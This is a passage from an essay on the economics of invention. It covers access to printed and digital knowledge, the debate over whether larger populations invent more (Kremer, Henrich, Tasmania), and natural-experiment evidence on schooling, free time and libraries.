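Weak demand and expensive type are the most convincing explanations for the period after 1727, given the low output and the later success of lithography. For the two centuries before that, the evidence is too thin to rule out an official restriction. A working press in the capital was not enough to give most people printed books, but readers could still turn to the empire's large trade in manuscripts. Low literacy probably limited access more than the shortage of printed books did. Historians usually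 put the literacy rate at 2 to 3 percent even around 1800.

### Obstacles in Europe

European readers faced milder versions of the same obstacles. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there, but only for about 20 years. The Catholic Church banned particular books but left printing itself alone. Nearly all of the earliest printed books were in Latin, which shut out most people who could read. It took until the late 1500s for both popular and scholarly works to appear in everyday languages. Most people still could not read in any language in the seventeenth century, when European printers produced half a billion books.

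Some knowledge never reached the printers because its owners made a living from keeping it secret. Venice, for example, forbade its glassmakers to take their methods abroad. Mokyr argues that secrets became harder to keep as knowledge became easier to access, and that this made patents more necessary. A patent gives inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works, so it widens access to the knowledge while restricting its use. Much craft knowledge was also hard to write down, and cheap books did little for people who needed to watch someone do the work.

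### Steam presses, the post and libraries

Most of the equipment in a print shop of 1800 was similar to Gutenberg's. In 1814 *The Times* of London began printing on a steam-powered press that made about 1,100 sheets an hour, compared with roughly 250 on a hand press. Paper was still expensive because mills made it from rags, but wood pulp made it cheaper in the second half of the century.

The post and the telegraph carried information rather than making more copies of it. In 1840 Britain introduced a flat rate of one penny for a letter to anywhere in the country, and the number of letters rose within a year from about 76 million to 169 million. In 1866 a lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic cut the time to send a message from around ten days to minutes. But a message of up to 20 words initially cost £20, so the cable carried market prices and news, while scientists continued to send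 their papers by post.

Public libraries also made reading cheaper, by letting hundreds of people share one copy of a book. In 1850 Britain allowed towns to fund libraries from local taxes, and the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie later paid for more than 2,500 library buildings, most of them in the United States. These decisions were political and charitable, but cheap books made the libraries much easier to stock.

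### The internet

Digital storage has made copying almost free. A book of 100,000 words takes about 600 kilobytes as plain text, so a one-terabyte drive can hold around 1.7 million such books. That is roughly the number of manuscripts that scribes in Western Europe copied during the thirteenth century.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 6 billion people were online in 2025, about three-quarters of the world's population. The share was 94 percent in rich countries and 23 percent in the poorest. More than nine in ten people live within range of a mobile broadband network, so most people who are offline have coverage but lack an affordable device, the skills or the interest. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation counted more than 65 million Wikipedia articles in over 300 languages, with nearly 15 billion views a month. Governments can still block access,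 as China has done with every language edition of Wikipedia since 2019.

Scientific publishing has grown quickly too. *The Strain on Scientific Publishing* (Hanson et al., 2024) reports that two large indexes listed about 2.8 million articles in 2022, 47 percent more than in 2016. Many of these require subscriptions that even rich universities struggle to pay for. In 2012 a Harvard faculty council complained that journals from some publishers were costing the library $3.75 million a year. Publishers have since moved towards open access, where anyone can read a paper for free. According to STM, their trade association, journals made about 40 percent of papers free on publication in 2024, up from 14 percent in 2014. Authors or their funders usually pay for this, often thousands of dollars per paper, so part of the financial barrier has moved from reading papers to publishing them.

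Readers have also bypassed paywalls by using Sci-Hub, a website that distributes articles without regard to copyright. Daniel Himmelstein and colleagues found that by 2017 it held 69 percent of the 81.6 million scholarly articles they could identify. Figures on legal access therefore understate what a determined researcher can read.

For books, copyright is the larger obstacle. Britain's first copyright law, from 1710, protected new books for 14 years, with one renewal. Protection now commonly lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Paul Heald took a random sample of new books for sale on Amazon and found more titles from the 1880s than from the 1980s. Anyone may reprint a book from the 1880s, but only the rights holder may reprint one from the 1980s, and most rights holders don't find it worthwhile. Google has scanned more than 40 million books but, because of copyright, can show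 only short extracts from many of them. Copyright may also lead authors to write books that would not otherwise exist, so its total effect on access is less clear than its effect on old books.

### Lost records

Some technologies that made records cheaper also made them less durable. Clay tablets last for millennia and parchment for many centuries, but the acid in early wood-pulp paper has left many nineteenth-century books too brittle to handle. Web pages disappear even faster. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of the pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later, and that 54 percent of Wikipedia articles had at least one dead link in their references.

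Scholarly papers are better preserved, but not all of them are safe. In 2024 Martin Eve checked more than 7 million digital publications and could not find over a quarter of them in any major archive. Most of these were still online, so the figure shows how many are at risk rather than how many have been lost.

A record can also survive in a form that nobody can read. Scholars still cannot read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by recording a new survey on laser discs. Within about 16 years the players were so rare that researchers had to write special software to recover the contents, while the Domesday Book of 1086 was still legible.

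The losses are much smaller than the gains. If half of all web pages vanished every decade, a web that doubled in size over the same period would still hold as many pages as before, and archived copies reduce the loss further. Material that nobody has thought to copy is at greater risk.

### Readers' time

Carol Tenopir and colleagues have for decades surveyed American researchers about their reading. The average scientist or social scientist reported reading about 280 articles a year in 2005 and 264 in 2012, spending roughly half an hour on each. About 2.8 million articles were published in 2022, roughly 10,000 times as many. At half an hour each, reading them all would take one person about 700 years of full-time work.

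Nobody needs to read most of these papers. Reviews, indexes and search engines direct people to the few that matter, and AI models can now search and summarise large numbers of them in minutes. These tools reduce Mokyr's cost of finding an answer more than the work of checking it, since a summary can be wrong and the reader has to open the paper to find out.

The number of researchers has grown along with the number of papers, so a profession as a whole can still read what it produces, but each member reads a smaller share. If the literature doubles and a chemist's reading time stays the same, the share she reads halves. She is then less likely to come across a useful result from biology, even when the paper is free and takes seconds to download.

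## Do larger populations invent more?

A larger population has more potential inventors, but comparing countries can't show whether it invents more, because ideas cross borders. Researchers have instead studied peoples who lost contact with the rest of the world, groups of students in laboratories, and sudden movements of refugees and scientists. Most of this evidence suggests that larger groups invent more, but it doesn't show how much more. Extra people may also add little if there are no research jobs for them.

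### Regions cut off by rising seas

Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges linking the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. These regions lost nearly all contact with one another. Kremer reasoned that regions with more land would have had more people from the start and, if people are the source of technology, should have been the most advanced by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

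| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers who had boomerangs and spear-throwers, while the Tasmanians had neither. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the four regions that were still inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120.

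Those odds are evidence only against pure chance, and don't show that land area mattered because larger regions had more inventors. Larger landmasses also tend to have more wild plant and animal species that people can domesticate, and Ashraf and Galor found that regions with many such species took up farming sooner. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

The densities at the bottom of the table are also a poor guide to technology, and the difference in tools is better evidence. Tasmania's range includes Australia's figure, though Kremer argues that Tasmania probably had fewer people per hectare of good land, since more than half of Australia is desert. But both populations were foragers, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) concludes that before farming, population depended mainly on climate and hardly at all on technology.

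Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. In his model, a region's density after t years of isolation is

d = 1 / (1/d₀ − k · t · T)

where d₀ is the density at the start, T is the land area, and k combines how inventive each person is with how many more people a better technology can feed. Kremer chose k to match the Old World. The model then gives 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, which is about right, but only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the figure in the table. Fourteen million is also a low estimate for the Americas, and a higher one would make the error larger.

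Kremer notes that the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 if the world had more people in 10,000 BC and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region. But the model is so sensitive that small changes can produce almost any result. Lowering k by 1 percent cuts the predicted density of the Old World from 4.85 to 1.9. The comparison therefore supports the claim that larger populations invented more, but it can't be used to measure the effect.

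### How small groups lose skills

Isolated peoples may also lose technology they once had. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how this could happen. Suppose every young toolmaker tries to copy the best toolmaker of the previous generation. Most end up worse than their model, because they miss some of what the expert does. A few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that someone surpasses the old expert. In each generation, average skill changes by

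−a + b · (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical copy falls short, b is how much the copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill improves if the total is above zero and decays if it is below.

A skill needs about 620 learners to keep from decaying if a is seven times b, and about 1,700 if a is eight times b. Henrich puts the Tasmanian population at 4,000 when Europeans arrived. Excluding children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given craft leaves about 800 learners. With that many, the easier skill would keep improving while the harder one slowly disappeared.

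Population has a much weaker effect in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. In Henrich's model, going from one million learners to two million adds no more to the pace of improvement than going from 1,000 to 2,000. Evidence that tiny groups lose skills is therefore little help in judging whether a world of eight billion people invents much more than a world of four billion.

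### The dispute over Tasmania

When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. Some of the difference seems to exist because Tasmanians stopped making tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanish from the record. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites, and Europeans reported that the islanders found eating fish disgusting.

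Henrich argues that such things would have been useful in the Tasmanians' climate, and compares the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived by similar means in an even colder place. The Fuegians made nets, detachable harpoons and bone-tipped arrows, which took 14 steps and seven different tools to produce. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

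Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They argue that bone points are the only artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which took more skill, even though in Henrich's model the hardest skills should be lost first. The fish bones are also uncertain evidence, since they may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

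Henrich suggests that the Tasmanians used some of their bone tools to make warm clothing, in which case they may have lost a whole set of skills along with a simple object. That is possible, but the case for a general decline is still weak. The case that Tasmania invented less is stronger, because it holds whether the islanders lost their nets and spear-throwers or never had them. Even so, mainland Australia was not completely isolated. Whoever brought the dingo there at least 3,000 years ago may have brought ideas too.

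Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best toolmaker. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learned from nobody else, the size of the group would make no difference. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people usually learn from their parents first and later from someone more skilled. In the model, copying the best toolmaker only some of the time slows the change in skill but doesn't alter the number of learners needed to prevent decay.

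Other cases suggest that small groups can lose useful skills. In the ancient Levant, a few potters who worked for the elite knew how to shape coiled pots on a wheel. The technique died out twice, in the fifth and third millennia BC, after upheavals destroyed the elite, even though it was more efficient than the hand methods that survived. It lasted only after many more potters had learned it. Its survival depended on how many potters knew it, and that number can be very small even in a large population.

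### Tool kits on islands and continents

Islands allow a broader test, because the sea makes it clearer who belongs to which population. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten Pacific island peoples around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tool and the parts in each. The science writer Matt Ridley cites a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, which has 16.

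Pacific island peoples with larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and their tools tended to have more parts. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. Based on these two alone, each doubling of population went with about a quarter more kinds of tool. But the Trobriand Islands, with about 8,000 people, had only 19 kinds, while Yap, with fewer than 5,000, had 43.

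Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such pattern. The archaeologist Mark Collard and his co-authors found that the risk of running out of food, as measured by temperature and plant growth, predicted the tool kits of 20 hunter-gatherer groups around the world, but population did not. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the reverse among 40 farming and herding peoples. Population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the number of parts, while rainfall and temperature had no detectable effect.

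Collard and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the contrast. Foragers may depend more on having the right tools for a risky environment, they may share information more freely, or population size may matter only above a certain threshold. The largest forager group in their sample had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming peoples were far larger. Such a threshold would be hard to reconcile with Henrich's model, in which population size matters most when groups are small.

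Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation, and only two supported an effect of population. A later tally by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, found that more than two-thirds of tests did not support the hypothesis. But these tallies are misleading if many of the tests share the same flaw. Henrich and colleagues point out that several of the negative studies reuse much of the same data. One treats nine Shoshone groups as separate populations even though Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. The population figures are also unreliable. For 15 peoples of western North America, the source behind most of the negative results matches a careful review of census estimates in only one case. It gives one people 360 members where the review gives 3,900.

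Errors that large could easily hide a real effect, so the negative results are weak evidence. But population is clearly not the only influence. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* points to Inuit groups of a few hundred people who made very complex tools. They may have learned from neighbouring groups, but people also need elaborate equipment to survive in the Arctic.

A more basic problem with the positive results is that better fishing gear feeds more people, so an island could have a large population because of its tools.

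### Experiments with groups of students

In a laboratory, experimenters set the size of each group, so better tools cannot have caused the larger groups. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make a tool, then drew an arrowhead or a fishing net in a computer game over 15 rounds. The net was more complicated than the arrowhead but earned more. Students could see how well others in their group had done and learn from them. Larger groups improved their tools more often, and small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

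Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that individual and group results bear on different questions and are not interchangeable. The group result matters more for invention, because if one person in sixteen makes a better net and the rest can copy it, the group has gained even if the average member did poorly.

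In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues set up chains of ten "generations" of students. Some students could learn from one member of the previous generation and others from five. When the task was to recreate a picture with image-editing software, performance improved over the generations when students had five teachers, but not when they had one. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie a difficult set of knots, and skill declined faster when each learner had only one teacher.

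Not every experiment has found that larger groups do better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Those who saw four had better planes to copy, but their own planes flew no further over the generations. Of these three groups, only those who saw one person's work improved, and they improved about as much as people who worked alone. The extra designs may have been too much to remember, which would be less of a problem for people with years to learn a craft.

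The experiments show that larger groups can preserve and improve skills better, at least when learners can tell whose work is best and have time to study it. But they involved at most 16 people, who were improving tools the experimenters had designed, so they are more relevant to Tasmania than to modern research.

### Refugees and émigré scientists

After the Second World War, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe arrived in West Germany, raising its population by almost 20 percent. The authorities settled many of them in rural areas because bombing had destroyed so much housing in the cities. Michael Peters used this uneven settlement to test whether more people make a place more productive. In *Market Size and Spatial Growth* (2022), he found that counties that took in more refugees had more manufacturing jobs and higher income per person in the long run.

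This is the opposite of what happens in a Malthusian economy. Peters estimates that the refugees raised West German income per person by about 12 percent after 25 years. That estimate depends on a model in which a larger local population leads to more new ideas. The county results measure jobs and income directly, but not inventions. The refugees may also have raised income by giving local firms more customers and workers, which could have made it worthwhile to build factories using existing methods.

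Patents measure invention more directly. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists from German universities, and some of the chemists among them moved to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared American patents in the émigrés' fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists, and reported that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Because the émigrés might have moved into fields that were already growing, they also predicted the affected fields from the work of all the dismissed chemists, including those who never reached America, and the result held.

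Most of the increase came from researchers who were new to these fields, while established inventors did not become more productive. If some of the newcomers would otherwise have invented in another area of chemistry, total invention rose by less than the increase in these fields. The émigrés were highly trained, and some were leaders in their fields, so their effect is evidence for the value of skilled researchers. The same number of ordinary immigrants would presumably have had a much smaller effect on patents.

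A later wave of scientists had a very different effect. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, over 300 of them to the United States. Soviet mathematicians had worked in relative isolation and were especially strong in certain fields. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, compared Americans who worked in those fields with Americans who did not. It found that Americans who competed directly with the newcomers published less, were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and were less likely to write a highly influential paper. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but there was no sign that total mathematical output grew much.

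The likely reason is that universities did not create many more jobs for mathematicians, and journals had limited space. When a Soviet mathematician got a post, an American often went without one. Research effort, S in the idea production function, therefore barely rose, even though more people were able to do research. So the study does not show that additional working mathematicians would have produced nothing. The chemists entered an industry that could hire more people as new research became profitable, which may be why their arrival brought more inventors into their fields instead of pushing others out.

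### Why didn't China industrialise first?

In 1800 China had around 300 million people and Great Britain about 10 million, yet Britain industrialised first. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that larger populations invent more, especially because China had been well ahead in paper, printing and much else.

Kremer replies in part that a country's total invention depends on both its population and how much each person invents, and that invention per person can vary enormously with laws, politics and income. Over a century or two, or between countries, these differences can easily outweigh the effect of population. Kremer expects population to matter mainly over very long periods, when good and bad institutions average out.

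A larger population can also reduce invention by making people poorer. If a population doubles while its land and technology stay the same, and land's share of output is one-third, income per person falls by about 21 percent. If each person's chance of inventing something falls by the same proportion, the larger population still produces 59 percent more inventions. The gain disappears only if that chance falls at least as fast as the cube of income. Kremer thinks this is possible, so his model does not predict that the most populous country will always invent the most.

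Ideas also spread between countries. British inventors could use discoveries from all over Europe, which had nearly 200 million people, and Europeans had learned from China. If Britons had relied only on one another, each would have had to be 30 times as inventive as a Chinese person for Britain to match China's total. If Europeans shared their discoveries freely, each needed to be only about 1.6 times as inventive.

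This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any populous country that falls behind can be explained by bad institutions and any small country that gets ahead by borrowed ideas. China's history is therefore better evidence of how much other factors matter than of the effect of population size. A 1.6-fold difference in inventiveness per person is modest enough that schooling, free time or access to books could plausibly account for it.

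## Do schooling, free time and access to records lead to more invention?

Inventors tend to be well educated and to live near universities and libraries. This doesn't show that schooling or books made them inventive, because curious people study longer anyway and rich cities can afford both libraries and laboratories. The better studies are mostly natural experiments, in which some people gained schooling, time or access to knowledge and similar people did not. They provide fairly good evidence that access to records leads to more invention, and mixed evidence that schooling does. There is very little evidence on free time.

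### Engineers in Finland

About a third of the Finnish inventors named on US patents from 1988 to 1996 had a university degree in engineering, compared with 2 percent of the working-age population. Before 1959, Finns could study engineering at university only in Helsinki and Turku, both in the south. Technical universities opened in Oulu in 1959, Tampere in 1965 and Lappeenranta in 1969. Someone from Oulu who turned 18 in 1958 had to move about 600 kilometres to study engineering at university, while a younger sibling could study in Oulu.

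Toivanen and Väänänen (2011), in *Education and Invention*, used the distance from a person's birthplace to the nearest technical university to predict who would get an engineering degree. Being 100 kilometres closer raised the chance by about a tenth. Each extra engineer produced about 0.3 American patents over nine years, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.6. They also calculated that if everyone had needed to travel to Helsinki to study, Finnish inventors would have had 13 to 20 percent fewer American patents.

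A plain comparison of engineers with everyone else gives only 0.12 patents per engineer. Distance may have kept out people who were more inventive than the usual engineering student. But living near a technical university could also help people invent for other reasons, such as local industry, and Nokia had research sites in both Oulu and Tampere. The main estimates adjust for the father's education but not for permanent differences between regions, so they come mostly from comparing people born in different places.

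Comparing people from the same province before and after its university opened partly avoids this problem. Around Oulu, the share of young people who became engineers rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent, and the number who became inventors rose from 0.4 to 1.9 per thousand. That is about one additional inventor for every 11 additional engineers. In the province around Helsinki, which had a technical university throughout, the ratio over the same years was one to 24. But the older people from Oulu were at least 48 when the patent count began, so they had fewer inventive years left than the younger group.

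Toivanen and Väänänen point out that some of the extra engineers might have contributed more to the economy in other work, even if they had patented less.

But counting only the engineers' own patents leaves out any effect on their children. *Parental Education and Invention*, which covers 1.45 million Finns, also uses distance to a university and finds that parents with a master's degree were much more likely to have children who invented something. This effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s. If good schools can give children some of what educated parents used to give them, the effects of parents' education and children's schooling don't simply add up.

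### Science degrees in Italy

Italy also opened scientific education to more people, but the number of inventors did not clearly rise. Industrial high schools taught applied science and engineering, but until 1961 only students from academic high schools could study these subjects at university. A law passed that year let industrial students in, at first through an exam for a limited number of places and from 1965 without a cap.

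Bianchi and Giorcelli (2017), in *Scientific Education and Innovation*, traced 46,473 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1973, and found 869 of them named as inventors on patents. The table shows how outcomes for industrial students changed relative to those for academic students, in percentage points:

| Finished high school | Share earning a science degree | Share who became inventors, top quarter by exam grade | Share who became inventors, other students |
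|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1964 | +4.0 | −0.02 | No clear change |
| 1965–1968 | +17.2 | −3.2 | +1.2 |
| 1969–1973 | +16.7 | −4.0 | No clear change |

Before the reform, 7.4 percent of the top industrial students became inventors, so the later drops cut that share by roughly half. Among those who finished school between 1965 and 1968, the gain among weaker students cancelled out the loss among the best ones. The 3.2-point loss among the top quarter of students lowered the overall share of inventors by 0.8 points, while the 1.2-point gain among the other three-quarters raised it by 0.9.

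The best students seem to have used their degrees to leave manufacturing. With only a high school diploma, they would have taken technical jobs in private firms, where people often work on patentable products. A degree let them enter public service or the self-employed professions instead. The patents they would otherwise have produced were probably not very valuable, judging by data on American patents. Those who still invented moved into different fields. In the 1965–1968 group, the chance that an inventor from an industrial school had patented in medicine, chemistry or computing rose by 26 percentage points relative to inventors from academic schools.

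Academic students are an imperfect comparison group because the reform affected them too. Some apparently avoided science once the industrial students arrived. Bianchi (2015), in *The General Equilibrium Effects of Educational Expansion*, also warns that a sudden expansion can change the quality of teaching and the value of a degree for everyone. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore made a second comparison, with students from commercial schools, few of whom studied science. The drop among top students was even larger, but the gain among weaker students disappeared, so the drop is better established than the gain. The gain reappeared when they looked only at people with science degrees and matched them with similar students from before the reform.

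*Education and Innovation*, a review by Biasi, Deming and Moser (2021), cites Finland and Italy as cases where wider access to technical education increased patenting. In Italy, it did so only among the weaker students at best. These results better fit the review's more cautious statement that there is little direct evidence so far that people's skills and knowledge cause innovation.

The two countries may differ because of what the new graduates would otherwise have done. Milan's industrial students already had technical training and could expect jobs in industry, so a degree added less to their skills and made it easier for them to work elsewhere. The Finns who enrolled because a university was nearby may have had less technical training to begin with, although nobody knows what they would have studied instead. As with the Soviet mathematicians, training more people who can do research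 adds little to research effort if they end up in other work.

### Literacy and the readers of the *Encyclopédie*

Both of these studies concern university degrees, but much of the historical rise in education was in basic schooling. Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tried to separate the effect of ordinary education in France from that of a small, well-informed elite. They measured ordinary education by literacy and the elite by subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an Enlightenment reference work that covered crafts and manufacturing as well as science and philosophy. A publisher's list shows where in France 7,081 copies of one edition from the late 1770s went. Places with more subscribers per person were no more literate than others, so the two effects can be separated.

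Between 1750 and 1850, a typical city with at least one subscriber grew by about two-thirds, while cities of similar size with none grew by about a third. Cities where subscribers made up a larger share of the population also grew faster. From 1700 to 1750, before France began to industrialise, the same cities had no clear advantage. Literacy did not predict growth. Total sales of the same publisher's books did not either, which suggests that what people read mattered more than how much they read.

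City growth is only an indirect measure of invention, but two other results are more direct. Cities with more subscribers per person later sent more innovations per person to the 1851 world's fair in London. In a survey of about 14,000 French firms from the 1840s, firms in regions with more subscribers were more productive, but only in industries where technology was changing quickly. The second result looks more like people adopting new machines than inventing them. Adoption and invention are hard to separate in practice, since a machine built for Manchester often needed changes before it would work in Alsace.

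This evidence is weaker than that from the Finnish and Italian studies because no event gave some cities more knowledgeable people than others. Subscribers were also rich, and could have helped their cities by paying for factories. Squicciarini and Voigtländer reply that the presence of noble families predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers. That counts against money being the whole explanation, though the presence of noble families is a crude measure of willingness to invest in industry.

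The results also do not show that basic schooling was useless. Teaching more people to read could have helped a city grow even if its initial literacy did not predict its growth. Average income, as measured by soldiers' heights, rose more where literacy rose more, but this may be because richer families sent more children to school.

Even if the elite did matter, more schools might not have enlarged it. Squicciarini and Voigtländer don't think the *Encyclopédie* created this group, which existed earlier and was larger in places with more Huguenots, a Protestant minority whom the state kept out of many public careers. This is consistent with the evidence from England, where the skills of a few mechanics and engineers seem to have mattered more than general schooling. Average years of education can therefore rise much more than the kind of skill that leads to invention.

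### College breaks and crowdfunding

The investor Paul Graham pointed out that Microsoft and Facebook both started in January, when Harvard students had no classes. In *Slack Time and Innovation*, Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018) tested whether this was more than a coincidence, using 165,410 American projects from Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund things they want to make. Colleges take their breaks in different weeks, so Agrawal and colleagues could compare a city during a college break with the same city in other weeks and with other cities in the same week.

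Breaks at leading colleges increased the number of new projects by 0.024 per city per week. The paper's headline increase of 45 percent is relative to an average of 0.052 across all 10,091 cities in the data, including many with no leading college nearby and hardly any projects. Cities averaged 0.396 new projects in weeks when a local college was on break. Without the break they would have averaged about 0.372, so the increase in these cities was closer to 6 percent.

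In their model, a project's value is

v = q · e

where q is the quality of the idea and e is the effort that goes into it. An hour costs a student less during a break, because there are no classes to miss. Suppose an idea of quality 10 gets 20 hours of work in term time and 30 during a break. Its value rises from 200 to 300. An idea of quality 2 might not be worth any time during term, but the student may give it 10 hours in a break and produce something worth 20. More free time should therefore lead to more excellent projects and more poor ones. The data fit this: when Agrawal and colleagues sorted projects into 15 groups by the money they raised, breaks added projects to the lowest group and to the highest ones, but not to those in between.

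Technology projects increased when top engineering schools were on break, and art projects increased when art and design schools were. Projects also increased during unplanned college closures for snow.

The main doubt is whether breaks led to more projects or only changed when people finished them. Agrawal and colleagues found no dip in projects in the weeks around a break, and their results hardly changed when they left out projects that creators had clearly put aside. But most creators wouldn't mention such a delay on a page that asks for money. The snow days strengthen this doubt, because a day off is long enough to finish a project and post it but rarely long enough to think of one and develop it. Also, many Kickstarter projects are films, games or albums, which few people would count as technology.

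### Inventions outside work

*What Inspires Leisure Time Invention?* (Davis, Davis and Hoisl, 2009) used a survey that asked inventors in Germany how they had come up with an invention covered by a European patent. Of more than 3,000 inventions, 6 percent began with an idea that came during leisure time. If these inventors had about as much leisure as working time, an hour at work was roughly 16 times as likely to produce the idea as an hour of leisure.

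That ratio probably understates how much leisure can contribute to invention, because more than 90 percent of the people in the survey were employees, and it left out amateurs who never apply for a patent. But the ratio may also overstate leisure's role, because an engineer who solves a problem outside work has usually spent the week working on it. Leisure-time ideas were more common in small projects, in fields that don't need a laboratory, and among people who discussed the problem with outsiders. *Leisure Time Invention*, the 2013 published version, reports the same pattern.

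The survey doesn't examine a change in free time or include a comparison group, so it can't show what would happen if people had more free time. Good studies of that question are hard to find. The most useful study would take a law or agreement that shortened the working week for some people and not for others, and compare how much each group invented afterward. Until someone does this well, the claim that leisure increases invention rests mostly on anecdotes and a study of student breaks.

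### Libraries

The evidence on access to records is better, partly because a library opens on a known date in a known place. Clancy (2021), who writes an online review of research on innovation, concludes from several studies of access that free sources of knowledge such as libraries and Wikipedia measurably increase innovation.

Andrew Carnegie paid for library buildings in American towns that promised to cover the running costs. Some towns qualified for a grant but then turned it down. Enrico Berkes and Peter Nencka compared these with the towns that went ahead, and found that patenting in the towns with libraries rose by roughly 10 percent relative to the others over the 20 years after a library opened. Towns that turned down the grant may also have been less willing to pay for schools or roads, so the libraries may not explain the whole difference. But all of these towns had applied for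 a library, so they are much more alike than towns with and without libraries in general.

Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger (2021) studied patent libraries. Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to read American patents had to visit the patent office or one of the few libraries with a full collection. The patent office expanded the network of these libraries after 1975. When one opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent relative to similar regions.

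Part of the increase may have come from libraries teaching people how to file patents for things they would have invented anyway. But local inventors also began to draw more on ideas from other parts of the country, as one would expect if they were learning from the documents. An early version of the study found that the effect disappeared once people could read patents online. This supports the idea that access caused the increase, and suggests that another source adds little once people have a good one.

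### Scientific books and journals

During the Second World War, the American government let publishers reprint German science books without the copyright owners' permission, which made the books much cheaper. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser (2021) compared them with Swiss science books, which the programme did not cover because Switzerland was neutral. Citations to the German books increased much more, by roughly 40 percent for every 10 percent fall in price. Scientists at poorer institutions accounted for part of the increase. Publishers presumably chose books they expected to sell, so reprinting other German books might have increased citations less. Scientists might also have been able to do the same work without the books they cited.

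From 1914, the First World War cut off scientists in Germany and its allies from those in Britain, France and the United States, and a boycott prolonged the separation after the war. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) compared scientists whose fields had relied on recent foreign research with scientists whose fields had relied on research from their own country. Those who had depended on foreign work then published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less Nobel-nominated research and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The drop was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent, so losing access to a few excellent papers may do more harm than losing access to many ordinary ones.

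The war also stopped visits, letters and conferences, so the loss of journals can't account for the whole effect. The result therefore overstates what a cheaper journal subscription would do. But it is some of the best evidence that scientists need one another's recent results, because it mostly compares people who were living through the same war.

In an experiment, Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley had new Wikipedia articles written on chemistry topics, posted a random half of them and kept the rest offline. The wording of later scientific papers moved closer to the posted articles than to the others. Random choice rules out most other explanations for this difference, but the effect was small, at well under 1 percent of the words in related papers. Similar wording also doesn't show that the articles led to discoveries, since a chemist might borrow a clear description of a reaction that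 she was going to write about anyway.

### Printing and translation

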